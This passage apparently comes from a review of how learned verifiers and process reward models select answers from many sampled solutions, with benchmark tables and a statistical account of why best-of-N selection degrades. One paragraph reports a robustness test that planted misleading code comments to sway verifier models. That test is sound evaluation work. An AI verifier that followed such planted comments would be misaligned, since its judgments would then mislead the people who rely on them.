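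The Multi-Sequence Verifier is a single extra network layer that works on the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers the generator computes for each token. It takes the hidden states of the final-answer tokens from all N candidates at once. Its attention mechanism, which determines how much each token's representation draws on the others, operates in three ways: across all candidates, within each candidate, and only among candidates with equivalent answers. The verifier also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer. It then averages the underlying scores of candidates with equivalent answers and outputs a probability of correctness for each candidate. The system returns the candidate with the highest probability.

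Kim and colleagues trained the verifier on only 224 problems, with 64 solutions to each generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They tested it on MATH and four harder collections of competition problems, using up to 448 problems from each. Among other methods, they compared it with a probe, a small network that predicts whether a candidate is correct from the hidden state of its last token alone. The table shows accuracy in percent, with 64 samples in every column except the first.

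| Benchmark | One sample | Majority voting | Probe, best-of-64 | Joint scoring, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.6 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 76.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.1 | 48.4 | 51.1 | 53.7 |
| AMC12 | 39.7 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 58.7 |
| AIME (1983–2024) | 27.5 | 35.9 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 24.3 | 27.9 | 33.4 | 35.4 |

Learned scorers clearly beat voting on the harder benchmarks. On AIME, the probe raised accuracy from 27.5% to 49.0%, while majority voting reached 35.9%. Joint scoring added less, beating the strongest alternative on each benchmark by 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points. The improvement of up to 6% reported in the paper's abstract is relative. It corresponds to the 3.4 points on AMC12, where the best alternative, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, reached 55.2%. AMC12 has only 134 test problems, so the difference is four or five problems.

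Joint scoring had no consistent advantage with four samples, but its accuracy rose on all five benchmarks as the number of samples increased from 16 to 64, by 4.8 points on AIME and 2.1 on OlympiadBench. When Kim and colleagues trained the same network to judge one candidate at a time, its accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 49.0% with 16 samples to 46.3% with 64. The two versions share an architecture, so the comparison isolates the effect of seeing the other candidates. The drop also shows that a scorer trained on mathematics can get worse with far fewer samples than the 400 at which the 2021 verifier peaked.

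Joint scoring does more than count matching answers. In one Omni-MATH example, only one of 16 candidates was correct. The probe scored it highest, but a weighted vote chose a different answer because no other candidate matched it. Kim and colleagues also tried using a random coin flip instead of software to decide whether two answers were equivalent. On Omni-MATH, the accuracy of the probe-weighted vote fell from 32.1% to 24.6%, about the same as a single sample. The joint verifier's accuracy fell only from 34.8% to 33.6% when it was trained with the coin flip.

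With three other generators, joint scoring again had the highest average accuracy, though its lead was only 0.7 points for one and 1.3 for another. The method also needs the generator's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private.

Kim and colleagues' tables do not include coverage, so the remaining selection gap is unknown. They do illustrate that a scorer's general accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well it selects. On AIME, the probe scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 95% of the time. These comparisons include solutions to different problems, so a scorer can do well by recognising easy problems, whereas selection requires it to tell apart solutions to the same problem.

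### Judging programs without running them

For code, one study, *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), measures the gap between verifier accuracy and coverage. Its trained verifiers read candidate programs and pick the best one without running any of them. Such a verifier could be useful when a task has no tests, or when running the code is slow or difficult.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 50,000 lists of two to five programs for competition problems. Exactly one program in each list was correct. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then named a program, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for naming the correct one. The researchers also varied how much reasoning the verifiers could write, from a short explanation to 16,000 tokens.

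They then had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model of medium ability, write 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, and had each verifier choose one per problem. A random choice was correct on 15.63% of the problems. Coverage, which they measured by running the programs, was 26.16%. The table shows selection accuracy for the verifiers with short explanations and those with the longest reasoning, followed in brackets by the share of the gap between random choice and coverage that each verifier closed.

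| Verifier size | Short explanation | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16.6% (9%) | 19.9% (41%) |
| 7 billion | 18.8% (30%) | 22.8% (68%) |
| 14 billion | 18.6% (28%) | 24.8% (87%) |

The best verifier came within 1.3 percentage points of coverage, far better than ArmoRM on MATH, which closed less than a quarter of the distance. However, this required a verifier that had twice as many parameters as the generator and reasoned at length about the programs. The small verifiers that worked well for Cobbe and colleagues on grade-school arithmetic would be a poor choice here. Increasing the verifier from 7 to 14 billion parameters made a difference only if it could also reason at length.

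A cheaper training method came close to the best verifier's accuracy. It used a fixed set of good and bad judgments instead of generating new ones during training. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained this way reached 23.8% accuracy at about a fifth of the cost. The 95% margin of error on all of these accuracies is more than two percentage points either way, so small differences between verifiers may be due to chance.

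Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested whether misleading comments in the code could influence the verifiers. They added comments that described wrong programs as, for example, the official solution, and correct programs as containing an error. The most accurate verifier's success rate on lists of two to five programs fell from 88.0% to 83.7%. For a verifier of the same size that wrote only short explanations, it fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. The weaker verifier evidently relied more on the comments, which is the sort of coarse heuristic that Cobbe and colleagues had suspected in 2021.

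The verifier was less accurate when the wrong programs were nearly correct. The 88.0% figure came from lists whose wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. In a separate set, where the wrong programs passed between 70% and 90% of the tests, the same verifier picked the correct program only 66.8% of the time. A nearly correct program may fail only on an unusual input, so a verifier has to trace the code carefully to notice the error.

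The LiveCodeBench test was easier than it may look, because correct programs were common on the problems that had any. Coverage was 26.16%, meaning that 276 of the 1,055 problems had at least one correct program among the 16 samples. On those 276 problems, a random choice was right 60% of the time, and the best verifier picked a correct program for 262 of them, or 95%. With thousands of samples per problem, many of the newly covered problems would have only a handful of correct programs among thousands of wrong ones. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested selection only with 16 candidates, so their results don't show whether the verifier could find a correct program that rare.

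## Does scoring each step of a solution improve selection?

Scoring each step clearly improved selection in a 2023 experiment where people labelled hundreds of thousands of steps in the generator's own solutions. Automatic labels and labels on a different model's solutions have helped much less. In one test, none of the step scorers beat majority voting on average.

### Turning step scores into one score

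A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. To train one, developers divide solutions into steps, often at line breaks, label each step as right or wrong, and train a language model to predict the labels. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution. If a ten-line solution goes wrong in line seven, the ORM's training data record only that the solution failed, while the PRM's data also record where.

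Best-of-N needs a single score for each candidate, so *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. The earlier marble problem can be solved in three steps: there are six pairs of different colours, there is one pair of yellows, and the total is 7. If a PRM scores these steps 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, the solution scores 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.90. A wrong solution counts a matching pair for each of the four colours in its second step and gets a total of 10. If its steps score 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95, the low second score pulls the product down to 0.28, even though the addition in the last step is correct.

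Multiplication also penalises long solutions. A solution with three steps scored at 0.90 each gets 0.73, while one with twelve steps scored at 0.97 each gets 0.69. The shorter solution is selected even though the PRM scored each of its steps lower. Solutions to competition problems are often long enough for this to matter. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 7.7 steps in 150 solutions to MATH problems.

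Taking the lowest step score instead would favour the long solution, 0.97 to 0.90. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' tests, where the PRM selected correct answers to 78.2% of 500 problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Researchers still use both rules. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores of PRMs trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and takes the minimum for PRMs with other kinds of score. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) uses the minimum because it worked better in preliminary tests.

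### Labelling the most convincing mistakes

Lightman and colleagues ran their experiment at OpenAI, and their data and test problems are still in use. They fine-tuned the generator and the reward models from the base version of GPT-4. People read the generator's solutions and labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. Neutral steps were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution. To qualify, each had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of screening questions.

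The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. To get that many problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of the benchmark's test problems into the training set. They tested on the remaining 500, which other researchers now use as a benchmark called MATH500.

The researchers collected about 95% of the labels in ten rounds. In each round, the generator wrote many solutions per problem, the current PRM ranked them, and people labelled the highest-scoring solutions with a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. The researchers then retrained it on the new labels before the next round. This focused the training data on the errors most likely to make best-of-N select a wrong solution. Labelling random solutions would have wasted much of the effort, since many wrong solutions contain an obvious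 error.

For the main test, the generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems. The PRM's top choice was correct on 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead widened as that number grew. The ORM did only slightly better than voting.

On the easiest fifth of the problems, adding samples slightly lowered the ORM's accuracy but not the PRM's. Cobbe and colleagues had found a larger decline of the same kind. Extra samples helped most on the hardest problems. In one hand-picked example, the generator correctly simplifies tan 100° + 4 sin 100° about once in a thousand attempts. A pool of 1,860 attempts would contain about two correct solutions, and the PRM ranked a correct one first.

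The PRM also made mistakes that a careful reader would catch. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob has six balls when he chooses, and two of them match the colour Alice gave him, so the answer is 1/3. The PRM missed the error in a solution that counted only one matching ball and answered 1/6.

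MATH problems and their solutions are widely available online, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second test, with 100 samples per question, on exam questions published after GPT-4's training data was collected. The questions came from AP exams, which are American exams for university credit, and from the AMC10 and AMC12 mathematics competitions.

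| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including the two in subjects other than mathematics. The individual exams are small, and its lead over voting in physics was two questions. The ORM did worse than voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the competition questions.

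### Same solutions, different labels

The large experiment does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the ORM and the PRM learned from different solutions. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, none of them from PRM800K. This gave it about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, whose solutions the researchers had chosen to be instructive. Training the ORM on a mixture that included the PRM's solutions did not improve the ORM.

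Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, which had used about 200 times less computation in their initial training. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM took the place of the labellers. The small reward models learned from identical sets of solutions, with between 1 and 200 per problem, and differed only in the labels:

- Step labels from the large PRM, up to the first mistake.
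- One label per solution from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed.
- One label per solution from the answer key.

Reward models trained on step labels were the best at selecting from 500 samples at every training-set size. Models trained on whole-solution labels from the large process reward model (PRM) came second, ahead of those trained on labels from the answer key. Answer-key labels do worse because they count a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The same PRM produced both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, and it judged the reasoning by the same standard, so locating the mistake must also help.

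The researchers also tested whether training on convincing wrong answers reduces the number of labelled solutions needed. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem, used it to score a thousand more per problem, and built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were its highest-scoring wrong answers. They estimate that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many labelled solutions to do as well. Retraining the small PRM between rounds brought no further benefit because the process was unstable, for reasons they could not identify.

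### Little difference on grade-school problems

A year earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had compared the same two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) and found almost no difference in final answers. They used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. They sampled 96 solutions per problem and chose the answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. They also had people check the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each system.

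| Selection method | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The PRM's advantage in final answers is about nine of 1,319 test problems. The rates of flawed reasoning are uncertain because the two people who checked each solution often disagreed. The ORM's rate is 0.6% if a solution counts as flawed only when both checkers found an error, and 8.3% if one checker is enough.

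To train the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. This gave 9,856 step labels, about one-eightieth as many as PRM800K has. The ORM was trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems, and the PRM started from the ORM's parameters. The comparison therefore measures what a small number of step labels add to an ORM that is already well trained.

Lightman and colleagues consider the two results compatible for this reason. In their controlled comparison, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed it as the number of step labels grew.

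The easier problems probably contributed too. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but agreed with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. In grade-school arithmetic, a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, and checking a step is easier than working out the answer. An ORM can therefore learn to check steps without being told which ones are wrong, so step labels add less. On harder problems, most solutions contain a mistake, so a label that shows only that there is one is less informative.

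### Why this scorer kept its lead beyond a hundred samples

The lead kept widening up to 1,860 samples, while selection in the 2024 test by Brown and colleagues levelled off at about a hundred. The very different scorers may explain this apparent conflict. Brown and colleagues used ArmoRM, a general model of human preferences. Lightman and colleagues used a PRM built from GPT-4 and trained on labelled MATH solutions from the same generator it would later judge.

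A scorer seems to work much better when it is trained on solutions from the model it scores. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to score solutions from PaLM 2. They report that even best-of-N readily selected solutions that the PRM wrongly scored highly, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differ from the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K. A new PRM trained on PaLM 2's own solutions worked much better. Fine-tuning the generator can also reduce a scorer's accuracy. When they fine-tuned PaLM 2 to revise its answers, the new PRM did worse on the revised answers than an ORM trained on them.

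The ranges of N also differ. Brown and colleagues went up to 10,000 samples, and nobody knows how the PRM would have done with that many. The PRM's widening lead over voting and the ORM doesn't show that its own accuracy was still rising quickly, since the lead could grow because the other two methods stopped improving or got worse.

The 2023 result also does not show that selection kept up with coverage. Lightman and colleagues compared the PRM with the ORM and with voting but did not report coverage, so the selection gap is unknown. It was at most 21.8 percentage points at 1,860 samples, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. In the 2024 test, the gap on MATH was already about twice that limit at 100 samples, partly because the Llama model is a weaker generator than GPT-4.

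The two results are compatible. A scorer trained on its own generator's most convincing mistakes can continue to outperform voting at much larger sample counts than a general-purpose scorer can, but the evidence does not show how often it fails to select a correct solution when one has been sampled.

### Labelling steps automatically

Human labels are expensive, and a new generator may need new ones. The usual substitute is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step and count how many attempts reach the correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight attempts per step. A hard label marks the step as correct if at least one of the eight succeeds, and a soft label is the share that succeed.

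Such a label measures the chance of success from a given point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is wrong, but each attempt to continue from it has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, by recovering from the error or by guessing. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, giving the wrong step a hard label of "correct", is 57%. On a hard problem, the method can also mark a correct step as wrong. If a correct step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 66%.

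Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team measured the damage with two tests. In the first, PRMs chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each problem in seven benchmarks. The second was ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and sound solutions, so a PRM that accepts everything scores zero. The table compares PRMs trained on different labels, including the Math-Shepherd labels, an older public set made with the automatic method.

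| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Automatic (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgments by a larger language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at finding mistakes, despite having the smallest training set. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, it classified 86% of error-free solutions as correct, compared with only 54% for the PRM trained on the Qwen team's automatic labels. This gap would be expected if automatic labelling marks many correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

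But none of this helped selection. Majority voting got 66.2%, more than any of the four PRMs, and coverage was 74.7%. OpenAI's PRM, trained on PRM800K, had clearly beaten voting on GPT-4's solutions. A PRM trained on the same data had no such lead here, though the generator was different, the scorer was much smaller and there were only eight samples. On MATH, where the human labels came from, this PRM got 86.9% and voting got 87.1%.

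Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N is partly the wrong test of a PRM. Generators often reach the correct answer through flawed steps, so a PRM that gives low scores to those steps may do worse on best-of-N than one that misses the flaws. They also found that many existing PRMs give their lowest score to the final answer step in a large share of solutions, which suggests that these models mostly score the answer and not the reasoning. Still, best-of-N accuracies within 1.6 points of each other are weak evidence for any ranking of the four labels. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger.

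The team combined automatic labels with a language model's judgments and kept only the solutions for which both placed the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, but training on the rest worked as well on ProcessBench as training on the judge's labels. The Qwen team used the method to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the PRMs it released in 2025, which became a common standard of comparison. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, list the F1 scores of the 72-billion-parameter version as 87.3 on GSM8K, 80.6 on MATH, 74.3 on OlympiadBench and 71.1 on Omni-MATH. The score falls as the problems get harder, which is where correct candidates are rarest and selection matters most.

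ProcessBench measures only whether a PRM can locate the first error. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, the benchmark PRMBench also labels the type of error at each step. Neither benchmark measures selection directly.

### Using step scores to guide the search

Step scores also allow a system to abandon a solution before it is finished. Snell and colleagues tested this on the same 500 MATH problems. They trained their PRM with automatic soft labels, based on 16 attempts from each step of PaLM 2's solutions, and compared three ways of using it:

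- Best-of-N scores complete solutions, and a score-weighted vote picks the answer.
- Beam search scores partial solutions. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the generator writes 16 opening steps, the PRM keeps the best four, and the generator continues each in four different ways. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete, and the same kind of vote then picks the answer.
- Lookahead search is beam search with a preview. Before the PRM scores a step, the generator writes up to k further steps, and the PRM scores the result. This costs k + 1 times as much per candidate.

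Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search, the most powerful of the three, generally did worst for the same amount of computation, partly because its previews used so much of the budget.

The results differed greatly between easy and hard problems, which the average doesn't show. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by the generator's success rate. On the easiest two groups, beam search got worse as its budget increased, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

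Beam search does worse on easy problems because the generator usually finds the answer without guidance, so guiding it adds little and creates more opportunity to exploit the PRM's errors. Best-of-N applies the PRM once, to complete solutions, while beam search applies it after every step and builds on the highest-scoring partial solutions, so a mistaken high score affects everything that follows. Some of the solutions beam search produced ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems, the benefit of the PRM's guidance outweighs these errors because it leads the generator to correct solutions it would rarely have found by itself.

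Choosing the method according to difficulty nearly matched best-of-64 with 16 samples. However, Snell and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 samples and did not count the compute this took, so a real system would need an estimate that takes much less. In early experiments on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues had also tried choosing one step at a time, which raised the share of wrong answers by one or two percentage points.

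Snell and colleagues got the best results by using only the PRM's score for the last step, rather than the product or minimum of all the step scores. This makes sense for soft labels, since the chance of success at the end of a solution already reflects everything before it. This is also how one would use an ORM, but the PRM selected better than an ORM trained from the same base model, and its lead grew with N. Training on steps can therefore improve a scorer even when selection uses only the last step's score.

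### Process reward models in 2026

Recent work has focused on getting good step scores from fewer step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes a PRM that learns only from whether whole solutions are correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its model has slightly higher average best-of-N accuracy than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM across six generators, although the Qwen model had additional large-scale step supervision. The comparison averages over pools of 8 to 128 samples, so it can't show whether accuracy was still rising at 128. It also uses only MATH500, the same 500 problems used in 2023.

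Some studies now include harder competition problems. *From Correctness to Utility* tests selection among up to 128 samples on MATH500 and AIME 2025. The PRM that Kim and colleagues used for comparison beat majority voting by about 11 points on AMC12 problems, but the PRMs in the Qwen team's best-of-8 test did not beat majority voting on average.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the scores differently, to decide how many samples each problem needs. PRMs often give probabilities that are too high or too low, and with these raw scores the system drew nearly the same average number of samples whatever its settings, so its accuracy hardly changed. Correcting the scores to better match actual success rates let the system use a wider range of budgets, and accuracy rose steadily with the budget for nearly all combinations of generator and PRM. The tests used problems from MATH500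 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The improvement shows that better-calibrated scores help distribute samples between problems, but it does not directly measure how well a PRM selects solutions from a large fixed pool.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that chose among full proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad by scoring each proof as a whole rather than step by step. Three versions of a Nemotron model judged up to three finalist proofs per problem. Each judge had to identify the milestones that a complete solution requires and give the proof between 0 and 7 points, as an olympiad marker would. A PRM that checks only the written steps could miss the omission of a necessary case, because every step in an incomplete proof can be valid.

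## Why does selection stall or get worse as samples are added?

Adding samples raises coverage, but it also makes the selector's choice less random, so a rule that favours a wrong answer returns it more often. Majority voting favours the generator's most common answer, while best-of-N favours whichever kind of candidate, correct or wrong, reaches the highest scores.

### Voting converges on the most common answer

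Suppose a generator answers a problem correctly in 30% of its samples and gives one particular wrong answer in 40%. The other 30% are wrong answers that rarely repeat.

| Samples | Coverage | Voting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

Voting improves slightly at first, because a common answer needs only a few repeated votes to beat the scattered ones. The vote is then between the two common answers. The wrong one leads by N/10 votes on average, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of N, so with enough samples the wrong answer almost always wins.

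On a problem whose most common answer is correct, voting accuracy tends to 100% instead. Bay and Yearick prove that accuracy over a benchmark therefore converges to the share of such problems in it. They call this limit the modal ceiling (the mode is the most frequent value), and it doesn't depend on N.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered about 27% of the 500 MATH500 problems correctly with a single sample. With the 256 published samples per problem, coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. On 43% of the problems, the model produced a correct answer that the vote did not return. Voting comes closer to coverage with larger models on easier problems. With 10,000 samples of each GSM8K problem, coverage was 100% for both of the Llama 3 models that Brown and colleagues tested, and voting reached 87% for the smaller and 97% for the larger.

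Voting can select the correct answer even when most attempts are wrong, as long as no other answer is as common. The 1-billion-parameter model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the MATH500 problems. More than half of its voting accuracy came from problems it usually got wrong, where its wrong answers varied so much that the correct one was still the most common. Wang and colleagues assumed this pattern when they proposed voting.

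It is harder to predict how soon the vote settles. Bay and Yearick suggest sampling roughly as many times as the effective number of answers, which measures how concentrated the answers are and equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer frequencies. Its median on MATH500 was about 13, but the vote needed about 64 samples. In the example above it is 4, but the wrong answer's lead doesn't exceed its typical random variation until about 70 samples. The effective number is too low in both cases because the time to settle depends mostly on how close the top two answers are.

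Weighting the votes by a learned scorer changes the ceiling but doesn't remove it. As N grows, an answer's share of the total weight becomes proportional to its frequency multiplied by its average score. In the example, the correct answer wins with enough samples only if its candidates score, on average, more than a third higher than those with the common wrong answer. Adding samples can't change whether this condition holds, because it depends on the generator and the scorer.

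### Best-of-N depends on the highest scores

Best-of-N can return an answer that appears only once, so unlike majority voting, it isn't limited to problems where the correct answer is the most common one. But a single wrong answer that the verifier scores too highly can make it fail, as in the marble problem.

Two hypothetical scorers rank candidates for a problem that the generator solves 30% of the time. Scorer A gives one in a thousand wrong candidates a higher score than any correct candidate can get, and it ranks every correct candidate above all the other wrong ones. Scorer B gives a fifth of the correct candidates a score that no wrong candidate reaches, and it scores everything else at random. A random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one 99.9% of the time with scorer A and 60% of the time with scorer B.

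| Samples | Coverage | Best-of-N with scorer A | Best-of-N with scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 96.5% | 59.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 93.2% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 49.6% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.1% | almost 100% |

Scorer A is far better with ten samples but useless with 10,000, because a pool that large nearly always contains one of its rare mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the same problem caused their verifier's accuracy to start falling after 400 samples.

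*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) develops this into a general theory. If a generator solves a problem with probability p, a large pool of N candidates has about Np correct ones and N(1−p) wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct candidate scores higher than every wrong one.

With two samples, the scorer matters only if one candidate is correct and the other is wrong. Let q be the chance that it ranks such a pair correctly. The accuracy is then p² + 2p(1−p)q, a gain of p(1−p)(2q−1) over the single-sample accuracy p. The second sample therefore helps exactly when q is above one half. A scorer's AUROC (the area under a curve described below) measures this same pairwise accuracy. Because it averages over candidates of every quality, it is a poor measure of how well the scorer ranks the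 few highest-scoring candidates, which determine the selection when there are thousands of samples.

Which candidates score highest depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). The second term grows with m while the mean stays fixed, so the kind of answer with the wider spread of scores eventually gets the highest score, even if its average is lower.

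| | Correct candidates' scores spread wider | Wrong candidates' scores spread wider |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates score higher on average | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong candidates score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

Yano and colleagues call the top right case reward hacking. It is the most misleading of the four because a test with only a few samples shows just the improvement.

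### When do the wrong candidates catch up?

Write μ_c and σ_c for the mean and standard deviation of the correct candidates' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of the wrong ones. In the reward-hacking case, μ_c is larger than μ_w and σ_w is larger than σ_c. Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives

μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n)

so √(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), and the crossover is at

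n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

The result is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. The table assumes that the means differ by 1 and that correct candidates have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of wrong candidates' scores | Crossover n* |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.2 | about 270,000 |
| 1.3 | about 259 |
| 1.4 | about 23 |
| 1.5 | about 7 |

The crossover n* is only a rough scale. The formula uses n for both the number of correct candidates and the number of wrong ones, and the approximation for the maximum is crude at realistic sample sizes. Yano and colleagues also note that n* marks where the wrong candidates' maximum catches up with the correct candidates' maximum, not the N that gives the best accuracy. In their synthetic tests n* agreed well with the observed peak, but it can be far off.

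In the case with a standard deviation of 1.3, if half of the candidates are correct, numerical integration puts the peak accuracy at about 71%, with between 10 and 20 samples. Accuracy falls to 64% at 259 samples and drops below 50% only after 3,000. It peaks so early because a candidate's chance of being correct rises with its score only up to a point. With the wrong candidates' mean at 0, that chance peaks at 73% for a score of 2.4 and falls to 42% for a score of 5. Once the pool is large enough for its top score to pass 2.4 regularly, more samples lower accuracy.

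A fallible scorer slows progress even when adding samples eventually leads it to select a correct candidate. With an oracle verifier, the chance of failure on a problem falls exponentially with the number of samples, N. Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed scores, it falls only as a power of N, apart from more slowly changing factors. If the correct candidates' scores have 1.2 times the spread of the wrong ones, the leading exponent is 0.44, so taking ten times as many samples cuts the chance of failure to about a third. If the spreads are equal and the correct candidates have the higher mean, the chance of failure falls more slowly than any power of N.

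Unlike the power law in coverage, which appears only in the average over many problems, this slowdown affects each individual problem.

### Tests on real reward-model scores

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues published, which gave them 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator. They scored the samples with six reward models from near the top of a 2025 leaderboard, then simulated best-of-N by repeatedly drawing smaller pools. The table shows accuracy for four of these reward models, on all problems and on those where reward hacking occurs.

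| Scorer | All, 32 samples | All, 8,192 samples | Hacking, 32 samples | Hacking, 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The decline in the last two columns is expected, because reward hacking by definition means that accuracy eventually falls. The more useful finding is that average accuracy over all problems kept rising while accuracy on some of them fell sharply. The average rose by only three to six percentage points for 256 times as many samples.

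Correct candidates had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, they had the higher average but the wrong candidates' scores were more spread out, which is the condition for reward hacking if scores are normally distributed. Taken literally, the theory predicts that accuracy will tend to zero in all of that 71%, yet average accuracy across all cases was still rising at 8,192 samples.

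One explanation is that many of the crossovers lie far beyond 10,000 samples. Putting the published score statistics for the smallest Skywork model into the formula gives a crossover of around 70 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems. For Pythia-12B's answers, it gives a number with more than 25 digits. (These statistics summarise many problems at once, while the formula applies to one, so they only illustrate how widely the crossover varies.)

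The other explanation is that variance is a poor measure of the upper tail. A scorer that gives some wrong candidates terrible scores has a large variance, but those candidates are never selected. On GSM8K, wrong candidates' scores had a longer lower tail than upper tail for all six scorers. The scores also often weren't normally distributed. When the smallest Skywork model scored Pythia-12B's answers, the normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the sets of correct candidates' scores and 23% of the sets of wrong candidates' scores. The general theory doesn't require normal distributions, so these results count against using variances to predict reward hacking more than against the idea of competing tails.

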